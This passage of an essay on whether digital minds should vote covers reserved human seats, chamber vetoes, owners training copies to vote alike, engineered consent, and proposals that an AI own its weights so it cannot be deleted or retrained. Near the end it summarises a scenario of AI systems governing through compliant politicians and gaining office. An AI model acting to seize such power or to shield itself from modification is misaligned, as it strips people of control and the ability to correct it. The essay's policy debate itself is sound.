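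If constitutional amendments need two-thirds of a 100-seat parliament, 34 seats are enough to block one. If humans were guaranteed 34 seats, each of the 9 million in the example country would have about 59 times the vote weight of a digital mind after ten years. This inequality is large but far smaller than the ratio of 1,024 that a freeze would produce. The guarantee would let humans block amendments only if their members voted together.

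Humans could have a separate chamber with a veto, while digital minds voted as equals in the other chamber. A veto protects existing law, good or bad, which is the usual drawback of paired chambers. This drawback would be worse if digital minds ran faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, they would wait 83 subjective years while the human chamber took a month to consider a bill. A veto limited to laws that threatened human survival or property would cause fewer such delays.

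Reserving seats for humans on the basis of their biology conflicts with the substrate principle, at least if some digital minds are accurate emulations of human brains. An emulation could have the same memories and experiences as its human original and still be excluded. The country could avoid this conflict by reserving the seats for minds that cannot copy themselves, which would include humans and any digital mind that gave up copying in a way inspectors could verify. Eligibility would then depend on a real difference in ability, and the seats would protect those who risk being outnumbered.

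People might well accept such a rule for themselves, because those who couldn't afford a garden-waste reactor would want protection from neighbours who could. A minority veto would protect them without giving them a permanent majority.

### Who decides what the voters want

These rules matter little if one company decides how all the copies vote. Vote-sharing would limit each lineage to one vote, but an owner with a million lineages could train them all to support the same party before an election. The owner would not have to buy property or pay voters, as English patrons had to do to control a borough.

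Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could use this power to create a large majority of digital minds that wanted to uphold protections for humans and would pass that wish on to the minds they designed. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer consent in this way, and compare it with genetically engineering children to have particular values, but find two differences. A child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some preferences for a machine. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the imposed ones, while a digital mind could perhaps be designed without that conflict.

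The first difference is real, but it doesn't justify every choice, because a programmer who has to give a mind some political disposition could still give it the ability to question that disposition. In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious about consent. They warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agreed to their treatment.

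*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises the problem that a mind's wishes may be shaped before it gets a vote. It imagines Emma, an emulated human brain that a company called OpenMind trains to be safe and useful. OpenMind can't get Emma's consent to the process that shapes her wishes, because the process has to start before she has them. It also deceives her for safety reasons, so any consent she gives later isn't informed. Emma has no vote, and OpenMind doesn't let her form or express political opinions because they might annoy its customers. If a new law then gave her a vote, her ballot would mostly reflect her training.

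A right to vote would therefore need other rights alongside it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making an AI the legal owner of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. Its former owner could then no longer threaten to delete it for voting the wrong way. The proposal treats this ownership as inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity. Copying complicates this, since a thousand copies would all have a claim to the same weights. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. That would make voters harder to reprogram, but it wouldn't help a mind whose earliest version already had the preferences its maker wanted.

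### The case against any vote

Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI systems are not legal persons, according to *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026). A bill in Ohio would declare them "nonsentient entities" and bar them from any form of personhood, and the paper lists similar bills in five other states. Terjesen and Ryall believe that philosophy, law and common sense all support these measures. They may be right about today's systems. But a legislature can't make a mind nonsentient by declaring it so, and Ohio's wording would still apply to a future system even if the evidence of sentience were much stronger.

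A narrower objection is that whoever controls an AI system would also control its vote. The law already treats corporations as persons for some purposes without letting them vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that letting such legal fictions vote would give extra votes to the people in charge of them. This objection is decisive against votes for AI systems that a company owns and can retrain, but much weaker against votes for a mind that owns itself and that nobody else can modify.

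Others worry about what digital minds would do with power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports considering rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote could clearly be one of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI systems gain individual rights in some countries and go on to hold elected office. By then, however, they have already been governing through human politicians who promise to follow their advice, and denying AI systems the vote would not have prevented that.

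The main argument on the other side is that denying a mind like Emma a say wrongs her. She must live under laws and economic arrangements that she can't influence, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* holds that any rational agent with her abilities has a strong interest in influencing them. A welfare officer at OpenMind who spoke for her would help, but could not represent her in the courts or the legislature, or in another country where the company might run her copies. The paper also argues that even a 1 percent chance that she has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify its treatment of her.

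That seems right about deception and deletion, because caution towards one mind takes nothing comparable from anyone else. But each vote given to a copy reduces the weight of everyone else's. A small chance that a billion copies matter is a good reason to protect them from harm, but a much weaker reason to let them govern. Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government must consider, from participants, who help make its decisions. Digital minds could be stakeholders long before anyone works out how to count them as participants.

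Public opinion may settle on something similar. Caviola and Saad asked experts what the public would think ten years after the first digital mind was created. The median forecasts were that 60 percent of citizens would believe digital minds existed and half would support basic protection from harm, but only 30 percent would support further civil rights.

A country that withholds the vote from digital minds also has to leave them out of the population count used to allocate seats. Otherwise a state could gain seats by attracting data centres, and its human voters would control those seats, as slaveholders did under the three-fifths clause. If an American court decided that digital minds were "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment, the states that housed them might gain House seats before any of those minds could vote.
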